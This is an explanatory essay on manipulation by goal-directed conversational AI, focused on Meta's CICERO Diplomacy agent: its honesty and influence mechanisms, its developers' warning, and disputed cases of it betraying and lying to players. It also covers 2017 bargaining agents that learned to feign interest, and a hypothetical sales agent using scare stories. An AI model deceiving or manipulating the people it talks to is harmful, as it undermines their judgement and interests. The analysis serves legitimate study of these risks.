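# Manipulation by conversational AI agents that pursue goals, and what their developers have warned

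## What is a goal-directed dialogue agent, and when does its influence become manipulation?

A goal-directed dialogue agent is an AI system that chooses what to say in order to bring about a result, such as a sale, a vote or a won game. Its partner is the person or AI system it talks to, and its principal is the person or company whose goal it serves. Sometimes these are the same person, as when a smoker sets up an AI coach to help them quit. When they differ, as they often do, the agent's task is to influence its partner for somebody else's benefit. In 2022 the developers of CICERO, Meta's agent for negotiating in the board game Diplomacy, warned that such agents could manipulate people. Companies have since begun to put AI sales agents on their websites, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

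Suppose an online shop for washing machines runs two chat systems. One answers questions, so when a customer asks what the extended warranty covers, it lists the parts and the price. The other is a sales agent, and the shop gives it one point for every warranty sold and nothing otherwise. When the customer asks the sales agent the same question, the best answer by the shop's scoring is whichever one leads to a purchase, whether that is the same list of parts or a story about a flooded kitchen.

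Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe a way to make the difference precise by diagramming the causes and effects around the system and looking for paths that lead from its actions to its score. If a path runs through some feature of the world, the system has an incentive to control that feature. For the sales agent, a path runs from the message to the customer's beliefs, then to the purchase, then to the score. If a system is scored only on listing the right parts, no path runs through her beliefs. Even when an incentive exists, a weak or badly trained agent may never act on it.

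### Where the goal comes from

Most current dialogue agents rest on a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. In the first stage of training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (the weights) to reduce its errors. The model learns by imitation to continue text as people would. Developers often then train it to imitate a smaller set of chosen examples, such as transcripts of good customer service. Neither stage scores the model's words by what they achieve. But human writing is full of flattery and scare stories, and Carroll and colleagues note that even novels contain examples of manipulation, often too subtle to filter out.

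In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies or whole conversations, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which replies people prefer. The shop could instead reward the model for each purchase. The model would then get the same reward whether it made the sale with a sound argument or a false one.

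The company running a model can also give it a goal without further training, by writing one into the system prompt. This is a block of instructions placed before the conversation, usually where the partner can't see it. A line such as "sell as many extended warranties as you can" turns a general chatbot into a sales agent. An agent's objective is whatever its training or instructions direct it to achieve.

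### Fair and unfair influence

Persuasion, broadly defined, is any influence meant to change what someone believes or does, by fair or unfair means. The table mostly follows two Google DeepMind papers that divide persuasion into kinds, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It also includes fraud in the everyday sense and uses invented shop examples.

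| Term | Meaning | What the sales agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Influence through relevant facts and sound reasons, which the partner can weigh and reject | Point out that the free guarantee ends after two years, that a new pump costs 180 dollars and that the warranty costs 60 |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the partner's ability to reason | Dwell on flooded kitchens with a customer who has just mentioned her anxiety |
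| Deception | A special case of manipulation: deliberately causing a false belief | Tell her that the two-year guarantee ends after six months |
| Nudging | Arranging a choice so that one option comes more easily, while the others stay open | Tick the warranty box in advance |
| Coercion | Forcibly narrowing someone's options | Threaten to cancel her delivery unless she buys |
| Fraud | Deception that takes money or something else of value from its victim | Sell her a warranty that nobody will honour |

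True statements can deceive. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who tries to keep a traveller off a plane by mentioning real, recent crashes. The sales agent could do the same by citing the most expensive repair the shop ever made. Manipulation can also work without creating a false belief, for example by playing on a person's fear. Coercion differs from both because it leaves the person's reasoning intact, since a customer who gives in to the delivery threat has reasoned correctly from a bad set of options.

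It is hard to say whether nudges are manipulative. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and more patients agree to the operation when they hear the first version. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to frame the odds in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) responds with an analogy to a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

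El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Most sales talk probably mixes the two in this way, and people tolerate much of it from human sellers. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another.

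### Must manipulation be hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is, at its core, hidden influence. This view suits digital systems well and explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people cannot resist or consent to an influence they do not notice. It has trouble with open pressure such as nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and neither does a sales agent that repeatedly asks "are you sure?" before it lets the customer check out.

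One response is to count pressure as a separate form of manipulation alongside trickery, but this does not explain what the two have in common. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, focuses on the influencer instead and argues that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants a result and does not care whether the method gives the other person any good reason for it. On this account, the nagging agent is manipulative even though it hides nothing.

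The choice of definition changes what engineers build. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what must stay hidden for influence to count as manipulation: the outcome sought, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was produced. On the last reading, any undisclosed AI text would count as manipulation, however honest its content, and labelling it would fix the problem. A shop that adopted the carelessness test would have to check whether the agent's pitch gives customers reasons to buy, because a label reading "AI assistant" would not settle whether the pitch was manipulative.

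### Must anyone intend it?

Even among people, manipulation may not require an intention to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports Marcia Baron's view that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who showers neglectful relatives with extravagant gifts. The gifts work as a guilt trip, though Joan does not consciously intend to make anyone feel guilty.

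The entry sets out several possible answers for machines. Manipulation might not require intention, or it might, in which case software never manipulates. Software might manipulate only in a looser sense, or it might genuinely manipulate whenever it influences its partner without concern for the partner's reasons. Another possibility is that the fault lies with a designer who took too little care.

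Whether AI systems have intentions is disputed. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of a state to bring about, and concludes that many AI systems qualify as agents with both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It argues that a model's words may map onto the world without the model intentionally mapping them.

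Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested part of this dispute experimentally. They gave each model 16 differently worded questions or decisions about each of 500 cases, in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models. The concept of belief is therefore useful for predicting what a strong model will do. This matters for deception because the usual definition requires that the deceiver not believe what it conveys. The experiment did not test whether a model intends to influence anyone.

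Researchers can make some progress without settling the matter. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they take no position on its mind or moral status. They also discuss a definition of an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. This suggests testing the shop's agent by changing the setup so that scare stories no longer sell warranties, then seeing whether it stops telling them.

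Other definitions depend only on the output or its effect. El-Sayed and colleagues call an output manipulative if it is likely to change beliefs or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the partner's decision-making. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, draws on the study of animal signals and defines deception by the false belief and the benefit to the system that induced it. Akbulut and colleagues include "deliberately" in their definition of manipulation, but they count manipulative cues in transcripts, which doesn't require judging whether the system has intentions. That seems the right place to start with an agent whose intentions are in doubt. The drawback is that a definition without intent also includes accidents, such as an agent that tries replies at random during training and happens to produce a scare story once.

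### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the treatment itself, because the agent works around the partner's own judgement. On their account, manipulation always does this harm. Outcome harm occurs only if the tactic changes a belief or an action in a way that goes against the partner's interests.

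How an agent influences someone doesn't determine whether she ends up better off. If the sales agent frightens the customer into buying a warranty and the pump fails in the third year, she has saved money, but the agent has still manipulated her. If it makes an honest case for the warranty and the machine runs for twenty years, she is 60 dollars poorer but has no complaint about how it treated her. Rational persuasion can have much worse results. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a person whom good arguments persuade to give a child a nutritious meal, and who has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model whose facts improve someone's health with one whose scare tactics damage it. Those cases are easier to judge than the ones above because process and outcome match.

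Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is harmful in itself. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that manipulation is common in ordinary life, including courtship. A more common view is that manipulation is presumed wrong, but the setting can cancel that presumption or a greater good can outweigh it. On this view, misdirection in a game is not wrong at all. That exception covers much of what players do in the board game Diplomacy, but it does not extend to shopping.

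Process harm and outcome harm are also measured differently. Propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative tactics, is a proxy for process harm. Efficacy, or how much its conversation partners' beliefs or actions change, is an imperfect proxy for outcome harm because it also counts people persuaded by fair argument. Developers can observe propensity before they release a model, but outcomes vary with the person. For example, advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

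### Three sources of the risk

An agent might tell a customer the story about the flooded kitchen for different reasons. In the simplest case, its principal orders it to. The shop writes in the system prompt that the agent should play on customers' fears, and the agent complies. Akbulut and colleagues included a condition like this in an experiment, where the system prompt told the model to use specific manipulative tactics to pursue a goal hidden from the participant. Criminals who use AI to talk people into sending money are another example. The intention in these cases is human, so identifying it doesn't require a theory of machine minds.

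An agent can also use manipulative means to pursue an innocent goal. A shop might ask only for more warranty sales, and its agent might start telling customers scare stories because they sell. In a comparison condition, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model the hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, and instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive. This only approximates an innocent goal, since they still told the model to push one side covertly.

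Training can also reward manipulation that nobody asked for. Suppose the shop never mentions sales, and instead trains the agent on the ratings customers leave after each chat. Flattery may raise the ratings, and so may a confident tone. Carroll and colleagues cite the suggestion that language models often sound authoritative when wrong because that tone persuaded the people who graded them. In a case like this, neither the system prompt nor the stated purpose is objectionable.

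A transcript will rarely show which of these happened, and they can combine, as when a shop gives a sales quota to a model that has already learned to flatter. The evidence is in the system prompt if the model was told to manipulate, and in the training set-up if it was rewarded for manipulating. Most developers publish little about their training set-ups.

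## What did CICERO's developers build, and what did they warn about?

CICERO is an exception. Its developers at Meta described how they trained and assembled it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), published in *Science*. A much longer supplement, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), gives the details. It contains their warning about manipulation and documents which parts of the agent they built to keep its messages honest and which to influence the other players.

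### The game

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control one of the European powers of 1901. A player who captures 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins outright. Before each move, the players talk privately in pairs. Then they all submit written orders at once, telling each army or fleet to hold, move or support another unit, including another player's. There are no dice, and when two equally supported units try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in. Players can therefore rarely advance without help from others, and nothing binds them to the promises they make to get it.

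A chess program can become very strong by playing against copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this does not work for a game that requires human allies, because the program may settle into habits that no human ally would expect or understand. CICERO therefore had to learn from people, using records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included the players' conversations.

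### From a plan to a message

CICERO's messages come from a language model with 2.7 billion weights. The team started with a model trained on internet text and trained it further on about 12.9 million messages from the webDiplomacy conversations. The model learned to predict what a player would write next, given that player's conversations so far, the board, recent moves and the player's skill rating. During play, the team set the rating to the highest of five bands so the model would imitate good players.

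A model that only imitated people would write what they typically say in a given position, regardless of what CICERO planned to do. So the team made the model write each message to fit an intent, which is a set of planned moves for CICERO and the partner it is addressing. For example, if the intent is for CICERO's army to enter Bulgaria with the partner's support, the model might write a request for that support.

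A planning module supplies the intent. It starts by predicting how likely each player is to make each move given their conversations, using a model trained on human games. Models that predict moves this way are easy to fool. In one test position, an imitation model playing England assigned a probability of about 94% to sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had never agreed to do, and the model assigned 85% to Belgium. Brown and colleagues say the model had probably learned to treat such thanks as a sign of the move, because in human games they usually follow a real agreement. They describe this as the model's vulnerability to manipulation through dialogue.

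The planning algorithm, piKL, corrects for this by assuming that every player wants a high score and also plays in a recognisably human way. Player *i* chooses a policy, meaning a probability for each possible move, that maximises

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda \, D_{KL}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ is everyone else's policies, and $u_i$ is the player's expected score. $\tau_i$, called the anchor policy, is the prediction from human games. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the player's policy departs from the anchor, and it is zero when the two are the same. $\lambda$ sets how heavily departures are penalized.

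Suppose that people in Italy's position attack France 80% of the time and Turkey 20% of the time, but that attacking Turkey would earn Italy an extra 0.03, on a scale where the total score is 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the formula predicts an attack on Turkey about 22% of the time, close to the 20% in the human records. The prediction rises to about 40% with $\lambda$ at 0.03, and at 0.001 Italy almost always attacks Turkey. Because CICERO has no way to tell which kind of player it faces, it draws $\lambda$ from a range of values, which runs from 0.001 to 0.3 before some adjustments for the position. It repeats the calculation many times, adjusting its predictions for each player in response to its predictions for the others.

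The expected scores come from a separate network, which the team trained by reinforcement learning. The network played against copies of itself in games without conversation, with a penalty for straying from human play. Reinforcement learning therefore taught CICERO to estimate the value of a position, but never rewarded a message for changing somebody's mind. Pressure to influence the partner could still arise later, when CICERO chose what to propose and which message to send.

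CICERO plans again each time it sends or receives a message. The language model writes candidate messages, and a series of filters discards the bad ones. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, such as a miscounted army or a reply that ignores the conversation. In games against people, they rejected about 53% of the model's messages.

### What the team built for honesty

Here, an honest agent says only what it believes or intends. The team's main method for making CICERO honest was to have the planner give the language model the move that CICERO really planned to make in the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate" but risks revealing an attack to its victim.

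The language model cannot tell a real plan from a false one. In one demonstration, the team gave it three different plans for England in the same position, and it wrote messages to match each one. If the planner had supplied a false plan, the model would presumably have written a plausible lie. CICERO's honesty therefore depends on which plan the rest of the system gives the language model, and a developer could change that plan without retraining the model.

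To train the model this way, the team had to label each of the 12.9 million messages with the plan it expressed. Using the moves the players went on to make as labels would have misled the model whenever somebody lied. A player who promised support and then attacked would have taught it that friendly promises go with plans to attack. So the team trained a second model, the intent model, to infer the plan from the conversation. To keep the most deceptive turns out of the intent model's training data, the team gave each turn a "lie score", the probability that some player would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. Removing them raised the share of correctly inferred orders from 93 to 97% on a test set of 194 messages.

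Even with those turns removed, CICERO's language model still trained on lies, with the professed plan as the label. A false promise to support an attack on Belgium became an example of how to talk when planning to support that attack.

The team also gave CICERO a slight preference for moves that fit its conversations. When it chooses its own move $a$, it maximises the expected score plus $0.003 \times \log \tau(a)$, where $\tau(a)$ is the anchor policy's probability that a person would play that move after the same conversations. Suppose the anchor policy gives a move CICERO has promised a probability of 90%, and a betrayal 1%. The promised move then has an advantage over the betrayal of 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.0135. CICERO would still choose the betrayal if it gained more than 1.35% of the total score, which is small compared with an average player's 14.3% share, so the preference mainly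 affects close decisions.

Finally, a filter checks for messages that contradict the plan. It estimates how likely CICERO's planned move is before and after adding the message to the conversation, and blocks the message if the probability falls by more than a small threshold. The team set the threshold using 1,013 messages from five games with an early version of the agent, in which annotators had found 20 mismatches. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) and also blocked 24% of the other messages. With only 20 cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 40 and 85%. The team also measured this rate on the same messages it had used to choose the threshold. If these rates held in later games, roughly one message per game that contradicted CICERO's plan would have got through.

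These devices covered only part of what players say to each other. An intent contained moves for CICERO and its partner, so no plan constrained what CICERO said about a third player's motives. A model that imitates people filled in the moves for later turns, so a promise about next season reflected what a human player would probably do. Because CICERO replanned after every message, it could announce a move it planned to make and then drop it before the turn ended. Critics have since disputed how honest CICERO was in practice.

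### What the team built for influence

CICERO's intent includes the move it will propose to its partner. To choose that move, CICERO first narrows the partner's options to the plausible ones, meaning those at least a tenth as likely as the most likely option. A move must meet this threshold in both piKL's forecast of what the partner will do and a model of what people in that conversation would discuss next. CICERO then picks the remaining move that is worth most to itself.

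For example, CICERO might play Austria and write to Italy, which could plausibly attack Turkey, attack France or stay put. CICERO would propose attacking Turkey if it expected to finish with 0.21 of the total score after that move, 0.20 after an attack on France and 0.19 if Italy stayed put. The attack may well suit Italy too, because piKL assigns a higher probability to a move when it benefits the player who makes it. But Italy's benefit only helps a move onto the shortlist of plausible moves, from which CICERO proposes the one that benefits CICERO most.

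A second device, the value filter, screens the wording of messages. Suppose CICERO plans to send its army north from Vienna against Russia this turn. The language model writes eight candidate messages to Italy, all of them true. CICERO predicts how each message would change Italy's moves, then calculates its own expected score if it carries out its plan. The messages and scores below are invented.

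| Candidate message to Italy | CICERO's expected score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey has left Smyrna empty, and your fleet could be there by autumn. | 0.214 | Kept |
| My army in Vienna is going north against Russia this turn. | 0.213 | Kept |
| If you go east, Turkey will have to fight on two fronts. | 0.212 | Kept |
| Shall we take on Turkey together? | 0.211 | Kept |
| Turkey has no fleet anywhere near yours. | 0.210 | Kept |
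| What are you planning this turn? | 0.208 | Dropped |
| France has left Marseilles empty. | 0.205 | Dropped |
| Once my army goes north, nobody will be defending Trieste. | 0.203 | Dropped |

The filter acts when the best and worst scores differ by at least 0.007, or when the best is at least 1.1 times the worst. Here the gap is 0.011, so the filter drops the three lowest-scoring messages, and CICERO picks one of the other five at random. The message it sends will be true, and may tell Italy that the army in Vienna is going north, but it will not mention that this leaves Trieste open.

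Brown and colleagues defend this kind of discretion by comparing it to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play rock. They also state that one of the two filters that select messages does so to "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent". By Carroll and colleagues' test, this gives CICERO an incentive to influence its partner, and the team built it in deliberately. The value filter is based on the assumption that "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". It scores each message by estimating how the message changes the partner's expected moves and how those moves affect CICERO's result.

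The team also limited the filter by calibrating its thresholds so that it would act only about 15% of the time, and by having it discard the worst messages instead of always sending the best. CICERO predicts that the other player will look after their own interests, so a message gains little by promising something too good to be true or by urging an obvious blunder. The filter had a moderate effect on quality. When human experts compared a message it had kept with one it had dropped and had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time.

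Keeping quiet about Trieste is good play, and few Diplomacy players would call it manipulation. The same filter would be harder to defend in a sales agent. If a customer asks whether she needs an extended warranty, a true and relevant reply might be that the free guarantee already covers the most common faults. Few customers would buy the warranty after hearing that, so the filter would tend to drop the reply.

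### Forty games

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation rounds. It sent 5,277 messages, about 130 a game, and faced 82 different opponents. Each game ended after the 1908 turn, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. CICERO's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played five or more games.

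It is unclear how much of this came from talking, since CICERO was also a strong tactician. The team compared the orders it gave each turn with those it would have given before any conversation. Talking raised the number of successfully coordinated support moves involving CICERO from about 2.1 to 2.6 a game, still below the 3.5 that human players managed.

In simulated games against six agents that imitated human players, CICERO scored 32.0% on average when it talked and 13.7% when it kept silent. Settings that made it send about four times as many messages raised its score to 50.4%, and switching off the nonsense filters did not lower its score. The imitation agents had learned from human games that lots of friendly messages go with friendly moves, so they cooperated more when CICERO sent more messages. Against six copies of CICERO, which plan before they move, the extra messages made almost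 no difference. The team concluded that imitation agents were a poor test of the value of dialogue. The result also suggests that anyone could exploit an AI negotiator built by imitation alone by sending it enough friendly messages.

### The warning in section A.3

The *Science* article refers readers to section A.3 of the supplement for "avenues for misuse of goal-oriented dialogue technology". That section, headed "Manipulation", covers a little more than misuse and is about a page long.

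CICERO's central technique is to control what a language model says by means of intents. Brown and colleagues connect this with the wider effort to make AI do what people intend, and point out that success may be undesirable if whoever directs the AI intends something harmful. They also warn of a danger specific to conversation, that "an agent may learn to nudge its conversational partner to achieve a particular objective". They write that in Diplomacy, any manipulation through intents is limited to plans in a board game, but that elsewhere the same technology might teach someone a new skill or defraud them of money.

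The passage does not separate misuse by a principal, such as fraud, from nudging that an agent learns without being told to, though the two need different remedies. CICERO's design is more relevant to misuse, since anyone who could replace its planner with one that pursued money would have a language model that could write whatever the new plan required. CICERO was less likely to learn nudging through its rewards, because its reinforcement learning involved no messages. However, the value filter selects messages for their effect on the partner without any learning, and section A.3 does not discuss it.

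"Intent" also means different things in CICERO and in the warning. In CICERO, an intent is a set of moves that a planning algorithm has chosen, while the principal's intentions are a person's purposes. An agent's words can perfectly match the moves it plans and still serve a purpose that nobody examined.

The team names two safeguards, research into telling machine-written text from human text and laws that require bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings, such as one that California passed in 2018. Both are meant to help people know what they are talking to, but neither restricts what the agent may say. The section ends with a call for further research "prior to deployment of these technologies in real-world applications". The team did not specify what that research would have to show before deployment.

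Meta's publicity included little of this. Its research post of 22 November 2022, *CICERO* (2022), advertised an agent that "negotiates, persuades, and cooperates with people". The post acknowledged that aligning language models with particular intentions, and deciding on those intentions, remained open problems. It suggested using such agents as video game characters and to teach a new skill, the beneficial one of the two uses in section A.3, but left out the other use, fraud. A shorter news release, also titled *CICERO* (2022), mentioned only beneficial uses. Meta's project website promoted the prospect of agents that would negotiate on people's behalf, and a companion page presented honesty as one of CICERO's strengths as a player.

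Meta released the code and models at the same time and asked researchers to build on them responsibly. A model that can talk only about Diplomacy is of little direct use to a fraudster, so this was not the deployment section A.3 had cautioned against. But the method was now public, and the research the team wanted done first had not happened yet.

### Where the warning came from

Section A.3 draws on two earlier works. Its remark about harmful intentions is quoted from *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), in which Gabriel considers what an AI system should be aligned with, such as a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, or moral values. Following intentions is better than following instructions literally, as King Midas learned when his wish was granted and everything he touched turned to gold. But people can intend foolish or cruel things, so Gabriel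 argues that there may be reasons to limit the role of intentions, however well an AI system follows them.

Gabriel deals mainly with one person and one agent. A negotiating agent also affects a partner who gave it no instructions and whose interests may conflict with those of the person it represents. Gabriel's proposal that AI should not act against human interests would also protect that partner. CICERO's objective includes no such protection, since CICERO uses the partner's interests only to predict the partner's actions.

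Section A.3 cites Weidinger and colleagues' *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) on the danger of nudging. The relevant passage is mostly about privacy. In its opening example, a user asks what to cook for dinner and the chatbot asks how they are feeling, which invites them to reveal more than the question requires. Weidinger and colleagues class this as an anticipated risk whose likelihood needs further study. They cite a single experiment to show that an agent can learn to deceive its partner.

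That experiment came from Meta's own laboratory, then called Facebook AI Research. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each side. The agents first imitated 5,808 human negotiations. Some then practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model and were rewarded for the points they won. The team found that agents sometimes feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".

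Mike Lewis, the first author of the 2017 paper, was also one of the four corresponding authors of the CICERO article. So the "prior work" behind the nudging warning leads back, through one intermediate citation, to a result he had published five years earlier. Section A.3 does not mention the 2017 experiment, though the CICERO papers cite it elsewhere as an example of a negotiation agent and as evidence that self-play can produce uninterpretable language. This is a pity, because the experiment is a much more concrete example than the general statement about nudging, and comparing the two systems would have shown readers that the 2017 agents received a reward for the outcome of what they said, while CICERO's language model did not.

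### Why the team did not tell the players

Section A.4, immediately after the warning, explains why CICERO's opponents did not know they were playing against an AI. The webDiplomacy site tells users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI agents. Nobody told the players that this applied to their games, and the league hid usernames during play.

Brown and colleagues give two reasons for not disclosing that CICERO was an AI. They wanted to see how well it could pass as a human, and they expected disclosure to spoil the comparison with human players. People behave differently towards machines, and in the team's earlier experiments without dialogue, several players said they had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it. The team also considered the rhythm of CICERO's messages, since an unnatural rhythm might have given it away. No message sent during the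 games suggested that anyone suspected an AI, although one player voiced a suspicion about an account in a chat after a game.

After the experiment, CICERO's developers told all the participants about it, asked for consent to publish their conversations, and gave them ways to contact the researchers. They were more open than Lewis and colleagues, who in 2017 told people that they were negotiating with other humans.

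The secrecy is defensible as a way to make the test fair. The stakes were low, and a player who gangs up on a known machine reveals little about how well it negotiates. The secrecy is still in tension with section A.3, which names disclosure as a safeguard in commerce and politics. On the strictest reading that Klenk discusses, every message CICERO sent would count as manipulation, including the honest ones, because the players did not know that an AI had written it. The team's second reason for withholding CICERO's identity, that it expected players to treat a known machine differently, also applies well beyond research. A company has the same motive for secrecy if its sales agent does better when customers think it is a person.

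## Was CICERO honest in play?

CICERO's opponents did not know that they were playing a machine, but its developers, Bakhtin and colleagues, wrote in *Science* that they had controlled its dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They also acknowledged that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

Public versions of the claim were stronger. Mike Lewis tweeted that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", though he added that it sometimes changed its mind. According to the blog post *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Meta's promotional video presented the agent as "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative". Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* said the designers had made it "totally honest". The Conversation's *An AI named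 Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* went further than Lewis, saying that CICERO "always plays straight" and does not go back on its alliances.

A player who sincerely promises support but later changes plans was honest when speaking, even though they broke the promise. Lewis claimed only that CICERO was honest when it spoke.

### The case from the transcripts

Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined transcripts of CICERO's games in their 2023 survey, *AI Deception* (not the 2025 survey of the same name), and concluded that it was "an expert liar". They argue that an honest commitment must be sincere when the agent makes it, and that the agent must then uphold it. They found cases where CICERO failed each requirement.

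Their most serious case comes from a game in which CICERO played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that CICERO cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had planned the betrayal with Germany before making the promise to England. CICERO won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

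CICERO also broke agreements. Again as France, it agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria.

In the last case, which didn't involve military plans, CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes during a game. When it came back, a player asked where it had been, and CICERO answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

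Later writers have repeated the harshest reading as settled fact. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangerous AI capabilities, states that CICERO engaged in premeditated deception by planning fake alliances. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a blog post, says that the *Science* article did not mention any misbehaviour. This is wrong, because the article mentions the contradictory messages. Park and colleagues make the fairer complaint that it did not report cases like theirs. But they quote Lewis's "never intentionally backstab" without his remark that CICERO sometimes changes its mind. Given that remark, the broken agreements are not evidence against his claim, but the North Sea case is, if Park and colleagues have read it correctly.

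### "It may change its mind"

Meta's team had given its explanation in a Reddit question-and-answer session on 8 December 2022, eight months before that survey appeared. One member, writing as MetaAI_Official, said that CICERO does not always follow through on what it has discussed, because it may change its mind, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, the team's expert player, wrote that CICERO only "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

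Other answers in the session were more guarded. Noam Brown, writing from the same MetaAI_Official account, said that when CICERO intends to attack a player, it "might strategically withhold details of its plans" from them. Another developer said that CICERO filters out only "the most egregious cases" of messages that don't match its intended move.

The broken agreements fit this explanation well. CICERO replanned after every message, so a sincere promise could be out of date within seconds, and nothing in the design prompted CICERO to tell the partner. Brown and colleagues explain that the model that decided when to message a player was not given CICERO's plans. A separate rule prompted a message when CICERO initially planned to cooperate with a player, but they describe no such rule for when it switched to attacking one. The value filter, which discarded messages likely to lower CICERO's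 score, would also have tended to remove a warning.

CICERO's reply to Russia is not good evidence of its motives either, though it reads like a confession. Bakhtin and colleagues say that their way of representing plans limited CICERO's ability to explain its actions. The language model probably wrote what a human player would say after such an attack. The transcript does not show whether the planner had expected Russia to attack.

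The North Sea case is harder for Meta to defend. But the order of the messages does not quite prove what Park and colleagues say it does, because an agent that replans after every message could have switched to protecting England and then switched back. Brown and colleagues also note that in these fast games a separate computer handled each of CICERO's conversations, so its messages to one player could lag slightly behind its conversations with the others. Writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds, so this lag might explain one stray sentence but probably not a whole exchange.

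A likelier explanation is that the promise was conditional. CICERO told England what it would do *if* someone invaded, but its intents were lists of moves and could not contain an "if", so no plan could have corresponded to that promise. The language model would have had to make up the promise from what a friendly human neighbour might write. If so, Lewis was wrong to say that all of CICERO's messages correspond to planned actions.

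CICERO could have made this promise without planning to deceive England. Bakhtin and colleagues state that it reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, and did not model how its words might affect a relationship over the game. Its planner therefore could not work out that feigning friendship now would help it in later turns. The value filter could still have favoured the promise within a single turn, since a reassured England is less likely to guard the North Sea. The transcript shows that CICERO gave two players incompatible assurances and benefited from them. Showing premeditation would require comparing each message with the plan CICERO held when it sent it.

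Meta's team made a comparison of this kind, though not on the disputed games. Two expert players, both authors of the paper, rated messages written for 126 Diplomacy positions without knowing which version of the model had written them. They judged 93% of the messages from CICERO's language model to be consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version given the board but not the plan. The messages were unfiltered, and filtering would have removed some of the 7% judged inconsistent. These results fit the description "largely honest" but don't justify extending it to "all its messages".

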